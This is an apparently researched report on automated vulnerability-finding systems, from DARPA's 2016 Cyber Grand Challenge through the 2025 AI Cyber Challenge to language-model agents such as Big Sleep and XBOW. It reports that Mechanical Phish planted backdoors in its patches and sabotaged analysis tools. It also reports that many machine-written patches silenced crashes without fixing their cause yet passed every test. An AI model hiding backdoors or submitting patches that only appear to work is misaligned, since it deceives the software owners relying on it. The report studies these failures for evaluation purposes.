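A binary doesn't mark which numbers are addresses. The number 134,512,899 could be the location of an instruction or a quantity that the program adds to something. The program will jump to the wrong place if the patcher doesn't update an address that it should, and will calculate the wrong result if the patcher changes a quantity by mistake.

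Mechanical Phish had to guess how to treat doubtful numbers in the programs it patched. This was easy in the contest because DARPA had compiled nearly all of its small programs without the optimisations that make code hard to read. A patcher that guesses right 99.99 percent of the time will probably make no mistakes in a program with 1,000 doubtful numbers, but it will make about 100 in a program with a million. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used the method successfully on more programs after the contest, none of them huge. They advise against using it on large real-world software because it can't guarantee that every guess is right.

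An owner also has to trust the system's builders. Mechanical Phish put a backdoor in its contest patches so that it could break into any rival that copied them. It also corrupted the files slightly so that common analysis tools couldn't open them, and added an instruction that froze a widely used emulator. The instruction also froze the organisers' display during the final. These tricks were fair in a game, and a product could easily leave them out, but a customer without the source code has no simple way to check that it does.

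Exploits were also harder to write outside the contest. For the program that asks for a name, Mechanical Phish could put its own instructions in the name and make the return address point to them. An ordinary computer in 2016 would usually block instructions stored as data from running, and its operating system would have placed parts of the program at random memory addresses, so an attacker didn't know where the name was. Mechanical Phish couldn't plan the steps needed to get around these defenses, which were to make the program leak an address and then build the attack from pieces of code already in memory.

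This matters for defence too, because an exploit shows that a bug is serious. Without one, a person has to work out which of a thousand crashes deserve attention. When Rebert's reports reached the security mailing lists, some people there thought each program's maintainers could judge the crashes best, since no outside researcher could know tens of thousands of packages. That left volunteers to sort through reports they hadn't requested, which was the most tedious part of the work.

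### ForAllSecure after the prize

Brumley and two other Carnegie Mellon alumni had founded ForAllSecure in 2012, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*. The article, written after the win, covers phones, self-driving vehicles and coffeemakers. Brumley had already looked at one such market, home internet routers. In 2016 he published the results of testing almost 2,000 images of router firmware, the devices' built-in software, with some of the techniques behind Mayhem. According to Techworm, over 40 percent of the images, from 89 products, had at least one vulnerability. The software also found 14 new flaws, which affected 69 versions.

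About 800 of the 2,000 images, or 40 percent, were vulnerable, so the new flaws can account for fewer than a tenth of the vulnerable images. The rest had known flaws. A machine that finds new flaws would have done little for their owners, who needed the manufacturers to write fixes or send out existing ones.

The company's main customer was the US military. In 2019 *DevOps Chat Mayhem Testing With ForAllSecure* described Mayhem as finding flaws in Defense Department software and still moving towards use on corporate systems. One corporate user was Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. David Haynes, a security engineer there, told Wired in June 2020 that he had given Mayhem sample photos to test the company's image-resizing software. Mayhem turned them into grey and black gibberish that crashed the software. Cloudflare then made Mayhem a regular part of its testing.

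On 11 May 2020, ForAllSecure (2020) announced a contract worth "up to" $45 million with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Headlines often omitted the "up to". *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity* (Eversden, 2020) reports that the contract ran for five years, so the ceiling averaged $9 million a year. The users were two Air Force cyber units, the Navy's ship-systems command and an Army research centre. All had been trying out prototypes, some for more than three years, while the company went through ten versions of the product.

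One big addition in those years was a set of security tutorials for users. Brumley told Eversden that the work had taken so long because a system in DARPA's contest "really only has to work for the developers", whereas a product has to install repeatedly at sites its makers have never seen. The contest had not measured how well systems could be installed at new sites.

The 2020 product also differed from the 2016 champion in that it found bugs and showed the user how to trigger them, but left someone else to write the fix. DIU's *ForAllSecure — Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* has "remediation" in its title, but the description covers only fuzzing and the automatic creation of security tests. It describes Mayhem as optimised for Linux and partly as help for the military's "small cadre of experts", but a few lines later suggests that the automation removes the need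 for a fully staffed team of analysts. Brumley's remarks fit better with the idea of helping experts. He told Eversden that the department had not been building security testing into its process at all, and that Mayhem added a "common sense measure" and automated it.

ForAllSecure raised another $21 million in 2022 and later changed its name to Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025 Bugcrowd, a company that pays independent hackers to find flaws in its customers' systems, announced that it was buying the firm. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that Mayhem Security had 11 employees and had raised at least $36 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the total at $38 million. By then the company's product mainly tested application code and the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

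Neither company disclosed the price. Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that the deal had nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion (*Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*). It seems unlikely that 11 people and a testing product could add that much, and Bugcrowd had a reason to make the purchase sound important. Mayhem's staff of 11, nine years after the contest win, is better evidence of how the business had done.

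### From Xandra to Proteus

GrammaTech, which built the second-placed Xandra with the University of Virginia, took a similar route with a more complete system. According to Bierman's *Proteus* (2024), the company combined more than ten tools, some much more finished than others, into a single product for modern operating systems. Bierman calls the contest's environment simple, controlled and academic.

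Proteus kept Xandra's ability to patch software. According to DIU, it works on Windows programs without their source code, looks for more than 20 kinds of dangerous memory error, and judges whether an attacker could exploit what it finds. It then recommends patches and applies them "if desired". Xandra had installed its patches without asking anyone, so the added choice suggests that owners were unwilling to let a system patch their software without their approval.

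GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Automation for DevSecOps Pipelines* reports that in 2021 a large Defense Department customer took over Proteus and used it to find and repair flaws in a complex mission-planning system. The paper doesn't say how many flaws there were or whether the patches stayed in place. Still, of the results reported from the contest systems in these years, this came closest to Walker's forecast, because a machine repaired software that people were using, although a person could still reject the repairs. GrammaTech later built its entry for DARPA's next challenge on Proteus, and in April 2025 it released Proteus 4.0, which runs on Linux as well as Windows.

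### Google gives fuzzing away

In December 2016, four months after the final, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The contest had little influence on it. Google had already been fuzzing its own browser for years and wanted to prevent another flaw like Heartbleed.

OSS-Fuzz leaves the preparation to each project's maintainers, who know the code. They write the build instructions and the drivers, and Google sometimes pays them for it. Google's servers then run fuzzers on the project continuously, including each new version. When something crashes, the maintainers get a private report with an input that reproduces the crash. They write the fix themselves, normally within 90 days, after which the report becomes public. Once a fix is in, the service runs the same input again to check that it worked.

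Five months after the service launched, Google counted 47 projects using it and more than 1,000 bugs found. By August 2023, when the AI Cyber Challenge was starting, the service covered about 1,000 projects and had helped people find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs.

These totals are hard to compare with the 11,687 bugs in Debian, because OSS-Fuzz ran for years on some of the most important open-source code, while Mayhem spent minutes on each program. The difference in fixes is easier to interpret. Debian's spare-time volunteers received unsolicited reports from strangers, whereas OSS-Fuzz reported bugs to projects that had signed up. That is probably part of the reason people fixed more bugs from OSS-Fuzz, though those bugs also tended to be more important.

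Goodman and Dinaburg thought Cyberdyne should follow the model of OSS-Fuzz and become a cheap service that connects to code-hosting sites and checks every change. They described OSS-Fuzz as the start of a revolution in auditing, but it was also a problem for anyone who wanted to charge for the same service.

### CHESS and the Robot Hacking Games

After the contest, DARPA brought people back into the process with a programme called Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS). It began in 2018 and aimed to add human knowledge to cyber reasoning systems so that they could find and repair flaws faster. Shellphish had tried something similar at DEF CON, where it used Mechanical Phish alongside its human players.

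This was a considerable but sensible retreat for an agency that had just excluded people altogether. An organisation that wants to find flaws doesn't have a contest's reason for excluding people, which is to prove that machines can manage alone. Every system that the builders took to real software had also needed human help with the preparation.

China copied the contest instead. It held its first Robot Hacking Game in 2017, according to a 2021 report by Dakota Cary of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. China had held seven such competitions by the time of the report, and its military was increasingly involved in hosting them. Cary saw a serious national interest in automating the whole cycle of finding, exploiting and patching flaws. That is a fair reading of the effort, but the number of contests doesn't show how good the machines were. An organiser can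 run a contest on small, specially written programs every year without the machines getting any closer to handling software as complex as a browser.

### Why so few people bought one

Even before the final, Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits opened a talk by asking why people rarely used automated tools for finding vulnerabilities (Dinaburg, in *New Perspectives on Automated Vulnerability Discovery*). There are four possible explanations, and they don't apply equally to finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities.

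Technical limits explain the slow progress of exploits and patches well, but they are a less convincing explanation for bug-finding. Mayhem was crashing thousands of ordinary Linux programs by 2013, three years before it won a contest on an artificial operating system, and Cyberdyne needed only a few workarounds before it could run on zlib. But the workarounds took skilled labour, which makes a tool less attractive to the organisations that would benefit from it most, those without skilled people.

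Weak demand partly explains what became of the contest systems. Brumley said that even the Pentagon had hardly been testing its weapons for flaws, and DIU blamed the department's buying habits for delays. But some organisations did want to test their software, and Google's service had no trouble attracting projects.

Many of those could simply use the free tools, such as AFL. A company with its own source code and a competent engineer could get much of what Mayhem offered by running AFL. Mayhem and Proteus had a clearer advantage for someone who had to check programs without seeing the source. The military has to do this because it runs a great deal of software written by contractors, and that may be why both companies found their best customers there. Neither company has said so, and a DARPA prize may simply have given them access to buyers at the Pentagon.

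The shortage of people to write and install fixes best explains the whole pattern. The Debian maintainers fixed a small fraction of what Mayhem found, and many of the vulnerable routers had flaws that were already public. An organisation without enough people to fix its bugs gains little from finding more, even at 28 cents each. Machines that wrote patches could have relieved the shortage, as DARPA had hoped, but of everything the systems did, patching worked worst on large programs and owners trusted it least.

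Counting customers arguably understates the contest's influence, though. About 70,000 of Mechanical Phish's 100,000 lines of code belonged to angr, an open-source toolkit for analysing binaries that Shellphish's laboratory had started before the contest. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that preparing for the final made angr far faster and more reliable, and that laboratories and companies around the world have since used it. The team behind Galactica used AFLFast, a version of AFL that is better at choosing which inputs to mutate. AFLFast's code is also public. Trail of Bits released its contest fuzzer, GRR, which could try about a million inputs an hour in a single process.

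It is difficult to say how much of this would have happened without the contest. AFL and angr existed before the final, and Google would have launched OSS-Fuzz anyway. Fuzzing did so well in these years that some researchers thought it had crowded out other approaches. *Arbiter* (2022), a paper on combining methods, argues that the emphasis on fuzzing came at the expense of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It notes that fuzzers have trouble with bugs deep inside a program because they first have to find an input that reaches them.

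## What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge patched small programs used only in the contest. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects, allowed language models, and gave more points for patching a flaw than for finding one. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024.

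Some of the finalists had competed in the CGC. Shellphish returned with a system called Artiphishell, and Trail of Bits with Buttercup. The team from the security company Theori included people who had worked on Mayhem. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, Lacrosse entered a renovated system almost ten years old. The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

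### Real projects with planted flaws

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct it from the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. They include members of three finalist teams, including the winner, and staff of the firm that organised the contest. These ties gave them reasons to judge the contest favourably, but they report its failures in detail.

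The organisers sent each system 53 tasks and scored 48 of them. The scored tasks came from 24 projects written in C or Java, ranging from libexif, a library of 16,000 lines that reads photo metadata, to the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. In 16 tasks, the flaws could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system received a change to the code and had to look for flaws it introduced. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole project and 6 for a change.

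The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. Systems could also score by finding flaws that nobody had planted.

Every scored project came in the format of Google's OSS-Fuzz, so it had working build instructions and test harnesses, the small programs that Trail of Bits had called drivers in its zlib audit. People had already written the harnesses. Only the five tasks that the organisers left unscored lacked them.

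Each team could spend $85,000 on rented computers and $50,000 on language models, or about $1,600 and $940 per task.

### Paying for patches and punishing mistakes

The organisers set the points according to how much work a submission would save a developer:

| Submission | Points at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on a static-analysis warning | 1 | 0.5 |
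| Bundle linking a proof, patch or verdict for the same flaw | −7 to 7 | −7 to 7 |

Teams scored more for a patch submitted in the last minute than for a proof of vulnerability submitted in the first. An entrant that did nothing would have scored zero, whereas it would probably have come third in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge.

A proof had to make the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. The organisers checked that each patched program still built and passed its tests, then ran all the teams' proofs against it. A team could therefore hurt a rival by submitting a proof that broke the rival's patch, and Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to look for chances to do this. Reviewers later examined the patches by hand.

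A multiplier reduced a system's score on each task if it made too many mistakes. Team Atlanta gives the formula, in which r is the share of submissions that were correct:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Suppose a system has submitted one correct proof and one correct patch, together worth up to 8 points. A wrong patch then lowers r to two-thirds and reduces the score by about 1 percent, or 0.1 points, while a correct one could add 6 points, so a single speculative patch is worth submitting even if it is unlikely to be right. But four wrong patches lower r to one-third and reduce the score by 20 percent. Theori allowed its system up to two speculative patches for every one backed by a proof. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without proofs, but the team turned that ability off.

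### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta built Atlantis from several systems. When a task arrived, a manager program built the project and gave it a share of the remaining money. Two bug-finding systems then ran side by side, one specialised in the project's language and one, Atlantis-Multilang, that handled both C and Java. They combined ordinary fuzzers, fuzzers aimed at particular lines of code, symbolic execution, and language models that wrote inputs. The manager repeated each crash to confirm it, discarded duplicates, submitted the proof, and passed it to the patching agents. Atlantis had eight of these agents, each with a different design, and stopped when one produced a patch that passed the checks. It then bundled the patch with the proof.

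The team had its bug-finders share little, so that one could fail without bringing down the others. The one specialized for C relied on heavy changes to how a project was built, while another, Multilang, avoided them. Multilang did better, producing 84 of the 118 verified proofs in the team's logs, although those logs are incomplete.

Buttercup followed a fixed sequence of steps and used models where older tools struggled. As Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) explains, Buttercup first built the project with sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it does something like read outside its memory. Then it fuzzed the project, while a model wrote small Python programs to generate better starting inputs. When inputs caused crashes, Buttercup grouped similar ones and started on a patch. One agent worked out the cause, another chose a strategy, another wrote the fix, and another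 studied failed attempts and suggested corrections. Trail of Bits thought mid-priced models would be good enough if each job was small. Buttercup processed three times as much text as Atlantis and spent about 70 percent as much on models.

Theori started from the language models and kept fuzzing mainly as a backup. Theori (2025) describes how its system, RoboDuck, worked on a whole project:

1. A traditional analyser called Infer listed possible bugs, and language models read the code and listed more. About 99.9 percent of Infer's reports were false alarms.
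2. A model judged whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck turned the probability the model gave to each word into a score, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per report.
3. An agent that could browse the source code investigated the top-scoring fifth, at about 50 cents each.
4. Another agent wrote a function that turned meaningful values, such as a user name and password, into the bytes that the harness expected. RoboDuck tested this function separately and reused it for other bugs behind the same harness.
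5. Agents running on three different models tried to trigger the bug. When one succeeded, the others stopped.
6. Meanwhile, a patching agent wrote a fix from the report. If a later proof broke the fix, the agent started again.

The second step, scoring the reports, cut the cost of investigating them. Having an agent investigate 10,000 reports would cost $5,000, while scoring them all and investigating only the top 2,000 costs $1,010. That is still more than the average model credit for a task, and RoboDuck also capped its spending on each task.

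Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems had agents that used models to write proofs directly, although Theori believed that no other team did this. But Theori's RoboDuck relied on such agents more than Atlantis or Buttercup did.

### What the models added to fuzzing

To find out how many of the planted flaws the older methods could have found alone, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that led to those flaws. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

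The finalists together found 22 flaws that this test missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that supplied a change to the code. A fuzzer can concentrate on the changed lines, but it can't find the programmer's mistake by reading them. A language model can, and it can then write an input that triggers the mistake.

Models also got past obstacles like the hash check that had troubled Driller, Shellphish's combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution. To reach several AIxCC flaws, input had to pass through similar transformations, including compression, URL encoding and Unicode conversion. A symbolic engine has to work backwards through such code by solving equations, whereas a model can recognise that the code decompresses its input and write a Python script that compresses the attack before sending it. Most systems had their models write scripts like this. The models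 also identified file formats from the source code and used them to build inputs such as a PDF containing a form, or a message formatted for the download tool curl.

There is decent evidence that the language models deserve most of the credit for the 22 flaws, though nobody has rerun the systems without the models to measure their share. Buttercup, RoboDuck and a system called FuzzingBrain added little except language models to basic fuzzing, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Team Atlanta and a team called 42-b3yond-6ug added directed fuzzing, an older way of steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, but in the code changes, neither found a flaw that teams without it had missed.

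Patching changed more than finding bugs did. Mechanical Phish had relied on general hardening, while the AIxCC systems fixed particular mistakes in the source code with changes a maintainer could read. In one task, a long function contained the same mistake in five places. Three systems fixed some of these flaws without a proof for each, because a model had recognised the pattern.

### Fifty-four found, forty-three patched

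DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that the finalists had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first thought it had planted 70 flaws, so early reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the percentages for the same counts to 86 and 68.

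| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first reports | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched, as a share of all flaws | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of flaws found | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The corrected announcement is still confusing because it says that teams patched 68 percent of the vulnerabilities "identified". The 68 percent is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, and teams patched 80 percent of the 54 they identified.

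These totals also combine seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. No single system came close to 54. The table shows each system's results. Its figures for correct patches are the submissions Zhang and colleagues counted, multiplied by each system's accuracy.

| System | Score | Flaws proved | Patches submitted | Patches correct | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
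| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

Real flaws also earned points, so some of these counts may include them. The best system therefore proved at most 68 percent of the planted flaws and patched at most 49 percent. Those figures are more relevant than 86 and 68 to someone deciding whether to install one of these systems.

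The 45-minute average covers only the patches that teams submitted, so it excludes time spent on flaws they never fixed.

### Real flaws

By DARPA's count, the finalists found 18 real flaws in the projects, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws. The project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. Every finalist found at least one of the 18.

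Other counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that reviewers reproduced 27 issues. The counts probably differ because checking continued after the awards ceremony and because flaws were separated from one another in different ways.

Woeste also gives reasons to discount some of the 27 bugs. Maintainers don't always regard a crash as a security problem. Apache POI, for example, tells its users to expect any kind of error when they open a document, so an input that merely causes an error isn't a security flaw there. Maintainers had fixed some of the other bugs before the reports arrived, and OSS-Fuzz had already reported another that was still unfixed.

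### Where the $152 comes from

DARPA's announcement gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the awards presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney), the contest's programme manager defines the figure more carefully as the cost per "task success", which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning, or a bundle. One flaw could therefore produce four successes, and a correct verdict on somebody else's warning counted as much in this average as a working patch.

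The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce, and Carney's slides don't show the calculation. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, and Zhang and colleagues count roughly 430 submissions as correct, which gives about $830 each. An average of $152 would require about 2,360 successes. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. Or it may have divided only the $82,000 that teams spent on language models, which would imply about 540 successes.

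Fixing a bug cost much more. Together, the seven teams spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. That overestimates the cost for one user, because all seven were paying to work on the same flaws. RoboDuck spent the least per correct patch, about $1,600. For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports a 2026 run that validated 948 Linux flaws and generated patches for them at a model cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

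All these figures exclude the cost of the people who built the systems, wrote the harnesses and reviewed the patches. Each finalist had also received $2 million for a year of development. Even so, $1,600 is cheap for finding, proving and correctly patching a serious flaw, though the contest didn't establish how many of the flaws were serious.

### Progress since the semifinal

The 2024 semifinal tested systems on the Linux kernel and four other projects. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems together found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug, in the database SQLite. A year later, seven systems found more than twice the share of planted flaws.

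Better models and another year of engineering must explain some of this, but the final's conditions were also easier. In the semifinal, a system had four hours and only $100 of model queries for each challenge, according to Trail of Bits (2024). In the final, it had 6 or 12 hours and more than nine times as much model credit. The semifinal also accepted a patch only from a system that had itself proved the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. The final dropped that rule and presented half of its planted flaws as code changes, which narrowed the search.

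The share of found flaws that teams patched rose much less, from 68 to 80 percent, so most of the improvement in patching came from finding more flaws.

### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis scored nearly 80 percent more than Buttercup, but its lead in finding flaws was smaller. BugBuster proved 41 flaws to Atlantis's 43 but finished sixth, because a fault in how it submitted patches lost it most of the points for those flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the gap in scores.

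Buttercup and RoboDuck were competing well until the third and fourth of the final's seven phases, then almost stopped scoring. A Wireshark task in the third phase probably caused this. Each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes when built, so a system that built them all needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

Atlantis failed on every task from Apache POI without reporting an error. Its patching code also skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid patching the harnesses by mistake. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been adding "ossfuzz" to the names of whole projects, which would have made Atlantis skip every file in them. The team fixed the code in time, and later found that none of the final's projects had such a name.

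RoboDuck finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup and would have taken second place without its 16.3-point accuracy penalty. Submitting patches without proofs wasn't necessarily a mistake. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches of that kind, worth up to 18 points before any bundles, and bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks caused most of the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent to every task would have finished in the top three. If that is right, the ranking depended more on whether a system could run for six days without anyone to restart it than on the quality of the team's ideas. Running unattended is a fair requirement for an autonomous system.

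### Patches that passed every test

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that is most useful to anyone thinking of installing machine-written patches. They gave two patching agents a proof and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis. Both used models from the time of the contest. Experts then read every patch that passed the automatic checks.

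| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Patches that experts judged wrong | Flaws correctly patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Without the experts, Claude Code would have appeared to fix 84 percent of the flaws. It actually fixed 52 percent.

Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, agents often dealt with an infinite loop by stopping it after a fixed number of iterations. Other patches blocked one way to trigger the flaw but not the others, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and the project's tests didn't detect the error.

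The best finalists' patches were more accurate. About 16 percent of Atlantis's and 21 percent of Buttercup's were wrong. Artiphishell submitted few patches, but all 11 were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The systems with high accuracy tended to test a patch against several proofs or have a model criticise it.

A later review suggests the problem is general. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers read 630 machine-written patches and found 20 to 40 percent of them wrong despite passing every automatic check. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found the same faults in two newer models, both from 2026, when testing them on six difficult real vulnerabilities.

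### What nobody solved

The finalists and the fuzzers in the later experiment missed the same seven planted flaws. Some required several cryptographic steps in a row. In one, the attack had to go through AES encryption and then a text encoding, and the models made small errors that accumulated. A model that used a tool for each step and checked the result might have succeeded.

Six flaws in a PDF library, all behind one harness, made the program run forever or use up its memory. Once a fuzzer had found the easiest endless loop, it kept hitting it and couldn't reach the others. A person would fix the first loop and carry on, but none of the systems tried that. Endless loops were also hard to patch because they produce little information about where the fault lies. Four of these loops were among seven Java flaws that nobody patched.

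Systems also missed flaws well within their abilities because of small details. One flaw in systemd, the program that starts most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems tried theirs once, got no crash, and discarded a correct answer.

### Comparing the two contests

| | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
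| What the machines received | Binaries | Source code with build instructions |
| Software | 82 small programs written for the contest | 24 real projects in C and Java |
| Ways into the program | The machine had to work them out, with recorded traffic to help | Organisers supplied test harnesses |
| Proof of vulnerability | Control of two registers, or four secret bytes | A crash or other abnormal behaviour |
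| Patches | Had to keep a service running during attacks | Had to pass tests, other teams' proofs and human review |
| Rivals | Attacked one another and could study each other's patches | Could not attack one another, though a proof could discredit a rival's patch |
| Resources per team | 64 identical servers | $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credit |
| Length | More than 9 hours | About 143 hours |

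The 54 flaws out of 63 found in AIxCC can't be compared directly with the 20 programs out of 82 that the CGC machines exploited. A crash alone didn't count in 2016, because the machines had to turn it into an exploit, which Mechanical Phish usually failed to do. AIxCC didn't require exploits, so it gives no evidence about whether its systems could have produced them. It also didn't test whether they could install a patch on a running service.

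Researchers can't measure progress by running the old and new systems on the same tasks, because the systems take different inputs. The 2016 version of Mayhem worked on DECREE binaries and could not read a Java project, while the AIxCC systems expect source code and a harness. The source code of the CGC programs is public, so someone could adapt them for the AIxCC systems. But the programs and their solutions may therefore be in a language model's training data, and adapting the programs would do part of the systems' work for them.

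The fuzzing experiment comes closest to a common measure for the two competitions. Fuzzing, which the 2016 machines already used, could find roughly half of the AIxCC flaws and three-quarters of those in C, although today's fuzzers are better. This suggests that less of the progress was in finding flaws in C than the headline figures imply, and more was in Java and in writing patches that a maintainer could use.

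### The seven systems since August 2025

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code, and all seven had done so by late September 2025. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) describes prizes of up to $200,000 for each team that got its system into use on critical software. In the same source, Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible for the challenge, said that people could just download the systems and start fixing their software.

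*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code of all seven systems in March 2026 and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems were built to connect to the contest's servers, which the organisers had switched off. One of them, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its own way of managing budgets and passing files around, so nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

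That judgement is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues were introducing their own software for running such systems, and their table shows that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits released a laptop version of Buttercup on the day of the awards. It needs 8 processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and an account with a model provider, and it lets the user limit spending.

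| System | Can it run without the contest's cloud? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Through OSS-CRS | Found 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed 9 |
| Buttercup | Yes, on a laptop | Trail of Bits maintains the laptop version but not the contest versions |
| RoboDuck | Yes, in a standalone version | Theori announced a commercial product, Xint Code, in December 2025 |
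| FuzzingBrain | Yes, in a standalone version | Found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had fixed 36 |
| Artiphishell | With a guide | No later finds in Woeste's account |
| BugBuster | No | Found 12 flaws in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software |
| Lacrosse | No | No later finds in Woeste's account |

The counts of later finds come from Woeste, and the entries about running the systems come from Chin and colleagues. Their software, OSS-CRS, runs a system on a user's own machine, limits its spending, and lets several systems exchange inputs and patches. In April 2026 OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that now also hosts FuzzingBrain.

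Team Atlanta, one of the winners, gave $2 million, half of its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory to keep looking for flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits, another winner, committed to maintaining Buttercup, according to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 3* (2026). In September 2026 DARPA hired Xint.io to examine messaging apps used in military communications, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

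The systems have found more real flaws since the contest than during it, but the teams that built them made nearly all of these later discoveries. DARPA had hoped that maintainers would run the systems themselves. OpenSSF still plans to have people check the systems' reports and patches before maintainers see them.

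## How well language-model systems find and exploit flaws

AIxCC did not require exploits, so most evidence of how well language models can attack comes from work done outside the contests in 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from companies that sell the models, though outsiders have checked some of the largest claims.

### Big Sleep and XBOW

Big Sleep is an agent that Google's security researchers built with the company's AI laboratory, DeepMind. It works roughly as a person would, reading code to find possible mistakes and running the program to test them. In November 2024 Google announced the agent's first find in widely used software, a memory error in the database SQLite. The agent had started from a recent change to the code and looked for related mistakes. Google then ran a fuzzer for 150 processor-hours, but it did not find the same flaw. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day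 they received the report, before it reached an official release.

In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Outsiders can check that the flaw was real, but only Google's own intelligence supports the claim about the attackers. A month later Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source programs. It said the agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, and that a human expert had reviewed each report before Google sent it.

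XBOW, a start-up, used its system to look for flaws in companies' live websites through HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes. In June 2025 the system reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking of hackers. The ranking depends on how the companies receiving the reports judge them, so it provides an outside check on the system's performance.

XBOW said it had sent about 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports as valid, while 208 reports were duplicates and 209 needed no action. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne required. The ranking rewards volume, so first place is good evidence that the system could find ordinary flaws on many websites, but weaker evidence that it could find the kind that take a top human hacker weeks.

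### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

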